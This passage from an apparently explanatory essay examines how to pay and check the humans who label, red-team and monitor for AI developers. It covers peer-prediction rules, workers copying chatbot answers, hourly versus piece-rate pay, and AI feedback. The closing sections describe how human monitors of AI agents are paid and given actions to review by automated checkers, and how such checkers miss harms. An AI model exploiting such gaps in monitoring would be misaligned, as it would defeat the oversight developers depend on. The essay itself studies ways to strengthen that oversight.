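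Shnayder and colleagues used 325,523 assessments from 17 online courses to check how often these problems would arise when students grade each other's work. Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler rule was safe from this kind of manipulation on only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with four or five.

The company only needs to know which answers tend to go together, not exactly how often. It can estimate this by splitting the items in two and using the answers from each half to set the scoring for the other. The method still assumes that items are similar and that workers can't tell which ones the company will compare. Under those conditions, no strategy pays more than honesty, and answering without looking earns zero on average. This guarantee doesn't cover the copiers in the table, because the model gives them answers that vary from item to item.

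### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested an older peer-prediction rule, by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, on about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom played in groups of three or four. In each round, every player secretly received M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which candy it was. Their pay depended on what the others claimed. Players couldn't talk to each other but could see a summary of the claims from earlier rounds.

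In one version, honest players could expect $0.91 a round, but they would get $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's. By the last round, about 46% of groups were all claiming M&M's and about 5% had settled on honesty. When it paid equally well for everyone to claim M&M's or for everyone to claim gummy bears, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

The researchers then changed the rule so that players would get $0.15 if everyone made the same claim, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. Almost no group settled on a single claim, but none settled on honesty either. In this experiment, peer prediction made people less honest than a flat fee did. Two-thirds of the workers who played alone for a fixed $0.90 a round told the truth in every round.

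But the experiment was an easy test of flat pay, because telling the truth about a candy takes no effort. A labeler on flat pay may not read the answers at all. The instructions also stressed that players could claim either candy, and the groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, which gave them time to coordinate. The rules of Dasgupta and Ghosh or Shnayder and colleagues might have done better, since they pay nothing for constant claims. The experiment still shows that strangers can find a profitable lie without talking, which is a good reason to be wary of any rule that would reward one.

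Other tests have been more encouraging. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by Leslie John and others in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used Prelec's truth serum. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) gave people a list that included made-up items and asked which ones they recognized. People claimed to recognize fewer of the made-up items when their pay depended on their truth-serum score.

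*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) used a polling platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and found that the two could perform similarly. Shnayder and colleagues also mention a 2014 study in which people didn't coordinate on empty answers, possibly because there were too many answers to choose from. All these tests took place before workers could ask a chatbot, so none of them shows how people behave when everyone can take the same shortcut.

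### A few trusted checks may work better

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that for every peer-prediction rule that doesn't rely on detailed advance knowledge of how answers are related, there is a situation where everyone is better off taking this kind of shortcut. Suppose students grade essays by length. Their grades will agree closely because length is easy to see. A rule that uses only the grades can't distinguish this agreement from agreement about the quality of the argument. Judging the argument takes more work, so if both kinds of agreement pay equally well, students are better off grading by length.

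They then ask whether their own scheme of checks by a trusted evaluator would work better if the company paid for unchecked items by peer prediction instead of a flat fee. For all the peer prediction rules they examined, the flat fee needs no more checks than peer prediction does and usually gives a stronger guarantee.

The copying example shows why. Suppose the evaluator is right 90% of the time and the company uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's score for the checks, at $20 a point. A careful worker scores 0.16 points more than a copier on each checked item, which is worth $3.20. If the company pays a flat fee for unchecked items, it has to check about 12% of items to outweigh the $0.375 of time that copying saves. Suppose it instead scores unchecked items against other workers' answers, also at $20 a point, and everyone copies the same model. Anyone who starts working carefully then loses $6.80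 on each unchecked item, so the company would have to check about 72% of items to make the switch worthwhile. Smaller payments for agreement would lower that figure, but never below 12%.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had disagreed, dismissing random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. They also proved that if each item has a small chance of going to a trusted rater, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium. But their proof assumes that raters who make no effort guess at random, whereas Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that all raters can see the same clue without effort.

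Chatbots make this worst case much more realistic than it was when the paper came out, when a critic could have objected that students would somehow have to settle on page length. Workers who have never met can now paste the same item into the same model without coordinating. For questions with a ground truth or a trusted evaluator, the case for simple checks therefore looks stronger than it did in 2016. When careful people disagree, the checks become far more expensive, and peer prediction is still useful if it can deal with copying.

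### Taking the AI's answers into account

Zhang, Pang and colleagues try to do this by having the company first label the items with a model that workers are likely to use. The company then sorts the items by the model's label and applies correlated agreement within each group. Among the items that the model labeled A, someone who copies it always answers A. Copiers therefore agree just as often on unrelated items as on shared ones, so they score zero. Two careful workers still score 0.27 in the earlier example, because they agree on which of the model's labels are wrong.

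The company has to guess which model the workers are copying. If the copiers all use another model that is also right 70% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes, they would score about 0.49, again more than the careful workers. The researchers suggest calculating a score for each model that workers might be using and taking the lowest.

To rule out every kind of cheating, the company's AI labels would have to account for nearly all of the agreement between cheaters. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that the labels generally don't. Even two answers from the same model to the same question are still related after accounting for a third answer from that model. A weaker condition is enough to deter people who copy AI answers or click at random on some items and answer honestly on the rest. After accounting for the company's AI labels, honest people must agree with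 each other more than copiers agree with each other or with honest people. This mostly held when the company and the copiers used the same model.

They then replaced some of the workers in existing datasets with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to another 20% clicked at random, and up to another 20% mostly gave the most common answer. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. On a dataset of 10,461 preference comparisons, this happened 85% of the time on average under the new rule, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement and 65% under simple agreement. The new rule was also more reliable. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure for ordinary correlated agreement was 43% or less, which is worse than guessing. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the improvement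 was only one or two percentage points.

These results are promising for spotting suspicious accounts but not good enough to justify dismissing people, since an honest worker would still score below a cheater about 15% of the time. Some of the original workers may have been cheating too, which would make the rule look worse than it is. But real cheaters might adapt by editing the AI's answers, whereas the simulated ones followed fixed habits.

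The reward for honest work also shrinks as AI gets better. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, careful workers would score 0.06 instead of 0.27, because the model would make few mistakes for them to agree on. The company would need to pay more than four times as much per point to give them the same incentive. The higher rate may be acceptable for questions of taste, where the developer wants to know how people differ from its model. For factual questions, a developer with such a good model might not need the workers.

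The idea could also help against other shortcuts. A company can easily calculate which of two answers is longer. If it sorted pairs by length instead of by AI label, raters who always chose the longer answer would score zero, even though they pass consistency checks and many gold questions. The theory covers any shortcut the company can observe, but Zhang and colleagues tested only AI labels.

### Scoring language models against each other

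*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which the paper calls an expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to read. The model that supplied the extra answer earns

score = log P(target answer, given the source answer) − log P(target answer)

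An answer earns log 2, or about 0.69, if it raises the probability of another model's answer from 20% to 40%, and loses the same amount if it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. The expert earns more for realistic probabilities. The developer can use the scores to compare models or as a reward in training, and nobody has to know the correct answer. Larger models in the Llama family scored higher, as expected if the score reflects knowledge.

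Models don't have to understand the payment rule, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. The paper guarantees that honest answering is a local optimum, meaning that small changes away from it don't raise the score. This doesn't guarantee that training will reach honesty from every starting point. Models trained on similar text may also share a false belief, in which case one model's mistake would help to predict another's and both would earn points for it.

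### Experts, rare harms and red-team findings

Oversight often depends on the person who notices what others miss, and rules that reward agreement can punish that person. Suppose half of the replies in a batch give a dangerous drug dose. A pharmacist identifies these 95% of the time, but the other raters are right only 40% of the time because the dangerous replies sound more confident. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the pharmacist would average −0.09 points. Their proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone who tries is right at least half the time, but a developer can't be sure of that on questions that need experts.

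The developer could compare pharmacists only with each other, which means paying at least two for each item. Prelec's truth serum could reward a lone pharmacist if the other raters expected even fewer people to see a danger. *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015) shows that asking people to predict others' answers can also reveal the right answer when most people are wrong, though not in every situation. Researchers at MIT have applied the truth serum to chess and medical diagnoses, where knowledge is just as unevenly spread. But the method needs many raters per item, so it may suit a few important disputes better than bulk labeling.

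Rare harms are harder still. If workers are right with probability *p* and a share *h* of items is harmful, two equally good workers score on average

2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h)

With half of the items harmful and 90% accuracy, this gives 0.32, as before. With one harmful action in 1,000, it gives 0.0013, so a point would have to be worth 250 times as much for the same reward. A monitor's pay would then depend mostly on luck. The developer could plant enough harmful actions to make them common, but it already knows the right answers for those and can score monitors on them directly.

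Most peer-prediction rules can't score a red-teamer's search because they need two people to answer the same question, usually along with many similar questions, and a new attack may be the only one of its kind. Paying red-teamers for matching each other's findings would also lead them all to search in the same places. The developer can still use peer prediction for reviewers who judge how serious a reported attack is, since several people can rate the same report.

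### Rules that workers have to trust

Workers have to believe that honesty pays, which is hard to see from a rule that subtracts points for agreeing with a stranger about a different item. Shnayder and colleagues avoid asking for predictions partly because people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities". Workers may not need to understand the rule, since in Weaver and Prelec's experiments the truth serum worked even on people who hadn't learned how it calculated their scores. But those people had to take the researchers' word that honesty paid, and a contractor who has seen colleagues dropped without explanation may not trust a data company as much.

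Scores also vary by luck. If the company compares one unrelated pair for each shared item, a hasty labeler will outscore a careful one about 20% of the time over 20 items and about 4% over 100. Shnayder and Parkes treat this variation as a question of fairness in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*. They simulated several rules on three million student assessments and found that scores varied less under correlated agreement than under the others.

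Most of the proofs cover only average pay, so they don't fully apply to people who dislike risk or to bonuses with a cutoff. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scoring rules under which honesty improves the whole range of likely scores, not just the average. Such rules have to be fairly simple.

The theory also assumes that people care about their pay and not about what happens to their reports. In the experiment in *Paying for the Truth*, farmers in India reported on their neighbors, knowing that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. A farmer might well give up a small payment to help a friend win. Similarly, a rater might give up some pay to make a model share their politics or to make it fail.

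A company could avoid many of these problems by using peer-prediction scores to decide whose work to check instead of how much to pay. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that letting the chance of a check depend on workers' reports might be a more efficient way to catch groups using a shortcut. An expert would then reread some of the work of anyone with a low score, and might find that a pharmacist who kept disagreeing with everyone was right.

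## Would other forms of pay, or fewer human collectors, solve the problem?

Audits and peer prediction add a measure of quality to a job that otherwise rewards quantity. A company can also change what it pays for or hire fewer people, but each main alternative removes one reason to do bad work while allowing another.

| Alternative | What it rewards | How collectors can game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
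| Hourly pay | Time on the clock | Go slow, or rush and then rest |
| Stable employment and reputation | A good record with whoever assigns the next job | Agree with that person |
| Payment by later use | Findings that someone acts on | Make findings sound striking, or claim a share of other people's |
| Games and volunteer projects | Enjoyment, status, points | Pick the pleasant items, or chase points |
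| AI feedback, with fewer people | Whatever the remaining people's contracts count | Let an AI do the remaining human work |

### Paying by the hour

*Incentive Structures*, a guide for customers from the data company Mercor, recommends hourly pay over piece rates, at least at the start of a project. It gives two familiar reasons, that people on piece rates hurry and that they skip long tasks. It also raises a practical problem that the economic models leave out. Agreeing on a price per task can take weeks, and the instructions will almost certainly change within a month. If a new instruction adds five minutes of fact-checking to each task and the price stays the same, everyone who follows it earns less per hour.

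Mercor has a stake in this advice, because its fee is a fixed percentage of what contractors earn. It keeps about a third of its revenue, so each extra dollar of wages earns it roughly 50 cents, whether or not the extra hours were necessary. It concedes that vendors paid this way may recommend people more qualified than the job requires. Mercor doesn't always pay by the hour, either. Its *Contracts* describes an arrangement, typically for rubric projects, in which contractors earn a fixed sum for a set of deliverables and get nothing until Mercor has approved all of them.

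Other companies disagree. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, from the data company Pareto, reports that expert labelers favor pay per task, but fast workers would prefer it regardless of its effect on quality. Datacurve, which collects programming data, pays only for code that passes tests and a reviewer's checks, according to Sacra's *Bounty-Based Coding for Correctness*. Pay per task is safest for work that can be checked this way.

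The best-known evidence for piece rates comes from the windshield company Safelite, where *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) reported a 44% productivity gain. An earlier version of the paper (Lazear, 1996) put the gain at 36%. In that version, the same person installed about 20% more windows after Safelite switched to piece rates. The rest of the gain came mostly from changes in who worked there, since productive installers became less likely to leave.

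Safelite also protected quality in a way that few data companies could copy. A badly fitted windshield usually broke soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to replace it unpaid, and buy the new glass, before getting more paid jobs. A labeler could also redo wrong labels unpaid, but someone would first have to find the errors. Safelite's installers also had a guarantee of about $11 an hour, close to their old wage, which protected them in slow weeks. Lazear warned that the case for piece rates was unusually strong at Safelite and that other firms shouldn't automatically follow.

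*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025) tested work much closer to labeling. About 3,000 people on Prolific spent five minutes typing out handwritten text. Most could choose between three cents per correct sentence and an hourly wage, which Herbst set at random between $1.20 and $21. Hourly pay reduced output by about 6%.

Who accepted the hourly wage mattered more. Herbst raised some people's pay to $21 after they had accepted a lower offer, so workers who had accepted different offers could be compared at the same final wage. With each sentence valued at three cents, those who had accepted $3 or less produced $5.65 worth of work an hour, while those who had accepted $10.80 or more produced $7.47. The raise itself had no clear effect on how hard people worked. A company that wants better workers therefore has to advertise the higher wage, because a surprise raise after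 people accept doesn't attract them.

These results concern speed. Herbst's output measure included every completed sentence, although about a fifth contained errors, so it can't show whether hourly pay made people more accurate. The session also ended after five minutes, so nobody could prolong it.

Over a longer job they could. If the careful labeler from the earlier example, who judges 15 items an hour at 90% accuracy, earns $15 an hour, the company pays $1.88 per bit of information. If the labeler slows to ten items an hour, the price rises to $2.82, still below the $4.21 the company paid for hasty labels under the piece rate. But a labeler can also rush through 15 items in the first 15 minutes and rest for the other 45. The count looks normal, but accuracy falls to 70% and the price per bit rises to $8.42, so rushing wastes more money than working slowly and also damages the data.

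Companies try to use surveillance to stop hourly workers from billing for time they didn't work. Mercor's hourly contractors must run a program called Insightful, and Mercor deducts time when its screenshots show no activity or unrelated work. The program's maker says in a marketing case study that Mercor had earlier overbilled clients for hours it couldn't verify. Screenshots can show that someone has left the desk, but not that someone is clicking around without reading. A labeler who sits still to think about a long answer may even lose paid time.

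The developer's contract with the vendor matters too. micro1, another data vendor, points out that developers often pay the vendor per task while the vendor pays its workers by the hour. The vendor then profits by rushing its workers, so a developer that wants the benefits of hourly pay has to check both contracts.

### The value of the next project

Mercor pays for logged hours whatever the quality of the work, but it warns that poor work may affect a contractor's chances of future projects. How well this works depends on how much future work a contractor can expect. Taking care pays in a given week if

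d × S × c/(1 − c) ≥ G

where *G* is what the labeler gains by rushing for a week, *d* is the chance that the company notices and drops them, *S* is how much better the job pays each week than their next best option, and *c* is the chance that the project will still exist the following week.

In the earlier example, rushing for a week saved time worth $150. Suppose the company notices rushing 20% of the time and the job pays $100 a week more than the alternative. If the project has a 5% chance of ending each week, a labeler who rushes loses an average of $380 in future earnings, so working carefully is the better choice financially. If the chance of ending is 20%, the expected loss is only $80. With these numbers, reputation no longer deters rushing once labelers expect a project to last less than about eight and a half weeks.

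Recent experience gives contractors reason to expect short projects. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which had involved thousands of workers, and offered them places on another at $16 an hour instead of $21. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor contractor, Katya, whose project stopped two days after she started. When she was offered another, she worked until she could no longer stay awake because she feared it would vanish too. People this tired and worried probably don't make their best judgments.

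Reputation also fails as an incentive if good workers lose access anyway. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker on Outlier who said the platform suspended their account for an unexplained policy breach and never paid them. One complaint can't show how common this is, but contractors who hear such stories will value a clean record less.

Sama, a data company in Nairobi, offered something closer to a stable job. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a job referral earned 37% more per month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training gained nothing. So the job itself was worth keeping, and people stayed for an average of 25 months as of 2020. If a job lasts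 that long and the other numbers above stay the same, even a 1.4% weekly chance of detection would make careful work worthwhile.

In April 2026, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people because Meta had ended one contract. By November, Sama was liquidating, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Labelers could not have prevented this by working more carefully.

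A data company can't promise that its customers will stay, but it can make a good record valuable after a project ends. It could give people with good audit results first choice of the next project, or pay them something when a project closes. In the example with a 20% weekly chance of closure, a closing payment of $350 to everyone in good standing would be enough to make careful work earn more than careless work again. Rewarding good records will get harder if the work disappears. In a passage featured by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza writes that any gig lasts only until machines can imitate it.

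Job security alone doesn't make people honest. The KGB officers in London had careers to look forward to, which gave them a reason to report what the Center wanted to hear. The prospect of future work makes people care about their standing with whoever assigns it, so it improves quality only if that person recognizes and rewards good work.

### Paying for findings that prove useful

A principal could also wait and pay for results. A red-teamer would earn more if a reported fault led to a fix, a monitor if a flag turned out to be right, and a labeler if their labels improved the model. This is attractive because it rewards what the principal wants, and collectors gain nothing by filing reports that no one uses.

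But the money comes late. A developer may know within weeks whether a batch of labels helped, but could need a year to learn whether a strange behavior in a test was an early sign of something serious. A contractor who expects a 50% chance of getting a $200 bonus will value it at $100 or less, and one who has been through a sudden closure may put the chance lower.

Credit is also hard to assign. Suppose two red-teamers independently report the same fault, and fixing it is worth $10,000. If the developer pays each of them for what it would have lost without their report, both get nothing, because either report alone would have been enough. If it splits the money, anyone who hears about a fault can claim a share by reporting it again. The problem is worse with preference labels, since removing one label from a million makes no measurable difference to the model. *Economics of Sourcing Human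 Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) names unclear attribution as an obstacle to paying contributors fairly.

Paying collectors when their reports are used also favors striking findings, since people act on alarming reports and rarely on reports that all is well. RYAN's reports reached the Politburo's daily briefing books, so the KGB officers who sent them would have earned a bonus under this scheme. A principal would have to judge whether a report improved a decision, which is much harder than checking whether anyone read it.

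A small part of the pay could still depend on later events. A developer could hold back a fifth of a red-teamer's fee for a search and release it after six months, unless someone has found a fault in the same area that was easy to find. Builders' customers often hold back money like this. The red-teamer would lose money by missing something obvious, but would earn the full fee for a search that correctly found nothing. The developer would need a neutral judge to decide whether a fault was easy to find, because the developer keeps the money if it was.

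### Work that people would do for nothing

Santy and colleagues think the whole approach relies too much on money. They start from a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked to draw. Children who had been promised a reward for drawing later spent less of their free time on it than children who hadn't, and the drawings they made for the reward were rated slightly worse. One explanation is that people infer their motives from their own behavior, so someone who draws for a prize concludes that the prize is their reason for drawing. Another is that rewards make people feel controlled.

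According to Santy and colleagues, data platforms have gone through the same process. Pay displaces workers' interest in the tasks, and they begin to optimize for speed. The platform responds with more incentives and tighter control, which displace still more interest. Splitting work into tiny, repetitive tasks makes this worse because workers lose sight of its purpose, and a chatbot then becomes an obvious shortcut.

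They propose to control individual tasks less and to design settings in which people produce data while doing something they value. For example, robot vacuum cleaners collect data about rooms while they clean. In the ESP Game, released in 2004, players produced millions of image labels for fun. The game paired strangers, who scored points when they typed the same word for a picture. Like any scheme that rewards simple agreement, this rewarded the obvious word, so the designers banned words that earlier players had agreed on.

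The evidence for crowding out is weaker for paid labeling than for children's drawings. The children already enjoyed drawing, but few people would compare 400 answers about tax law in their free time, so there may be little interest for money to displace. The Safelite data show that stronger incentives don't always backfire. Lazear considered the data a clear refutation of the claim that monetary incentives reduce output, but that is too strong as a general conclusion, since the installers were already working for wages and windshields are easy to check.

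Santy and colleagues admit several limits. They know of no machine-learning project that has collected data through games for long. Games also attract some groups more than others, which matters if a developer wants to know what people in general prefer. And contributors may rebel if they feel exploited, as some users of the programming forum Stack Overflow did when they altered or deleted their posts to keep them out of AI training.

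Volunteers also choose what they work on, and much of the necessary work is tedious or harmful. Koebler found Kenyan workers doing the work behind sex chatbots as well as AI training and moderation. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that moderators in Nairobi who reviewed violent and graphic posts for Meta say the job damaged their mental health. Nobody should disguise that work as a game. The people who do it need good pay, limited exposure to harmful material and proper care.

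The argument is more convincing where the work is interesting. The curl project, for example, still receives plenty of accurate reports without paying for them. Santy and colleagues suggest recognizing contributors afterwards instead of promising a reward in advance. A developer could do this for unusual red-team findings, but people would come to expect recognition if they received it every time.

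### Replacing human raters with AI

If human judgments are hard to buy, a developer can ask a model for judgments instead. In an influential version that Anthropic described in 2022, a model produced the harmlessness labels by comparing answers against a short list of written principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. Developers now also use models to grade answers against detailed rubrics and to filter preference data.

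This hasn't made people unnecessary. Mercor earned more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write the criteria for good work in fields such as finance and advertising, where computers can't test the result. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of what made those answers ideal, and each task took hours.

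Errors in rubrics spread further than errors in labels. A labeler who wrongly prefers a legal memo because it cites more cases adds one bad label, but an expert whose rubric awards a point for each case cited causes the same mistake in every grade the AI gives with it. Averaging won't remove the error, because it is systematic. An expert who earns a fixed sum per approved rubric will be tempted to choose criteria that are quick to write and easy to approve.

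People also have to label the validation set, the examples a developer uses to check how accurate its AI rater is. Suppose a developer tests two AI raters on 500 pairs to choose between them. One is right 90% of the time, the other 85%, and their errors are independent. If the human labels are perfect, the developer will pick the worse rater less than 1% of the time. If 20% of the human labels are wrong at random, it will pick the worse rater about 8% of the time, and that rater may go on to label millions of pairs. If the human labelers share a bias toward long answers, the test will favor whichever rater has the same bias.

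The labelers may also have used AI. Futurism reported that a Mercor spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. If people copy their validation labels from the model the developer is testing, the model will appear almost perfect, and the developer will have paid for a check that isn't independent.

Still, a smaller set of human data is easier to protect. Three experts who each spend ten minutes on all 500 pairs, at $100 an hour, cost $25,000. A million labels at 50 cents each cost $500,000. A developer that moves to AI feedback can therefore afford to pay the people it keeps by the hour, let them work slowly and check their work repeatedly, though it will be tempted to cut this spending too.

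### Which remedy fits which collector

Labelers can keep a piece rate when tests reliably catch bad work and guessing doesn't pay, as with Datacurve's code. For preference labels, an advertised hourly wage high enough to attract careful people is better, combined with gold questions, repeated items and a record that counts toward the next project. The record should depend on those checks, not on agreement with a reviewer. Experts who write rubrics need the same terms, plus a second expert who works independently and tries to find bad answers that score well.

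The best pay for red-teamers is a fixed fee for an agreed search, plus bounties for unusual faults, with a small sum held back to discourage carelessness. They are also the collectors most likely to be motivated by curiosity, so a developer should give them some time to follow their own ideas.

The case for steady employment is strongest for monitors. Paying them by later use would make no sense, since most of them may never see a catastrophic action, and paying them per flag or per decision would change how readily they flag an action. They should earn a flat hourly wage, and whether they keep their jobs should depend on how well they handle planted cases, with misses and false alarms scored separately. No experiment has tested this arrangement on people who supervise AI agents.

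AI can help monitors most by selecting which actions they read. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and an automated checker sends the human monitor nine of them along with 100 harmless ones. About one in twelve of the actions the monitor reads is then harmful, so harm is common enough that people keep expecting it. The checker misses the tenth harmful action, and the developer will learn about such misses only if people also read a random sample of the actions it approved.
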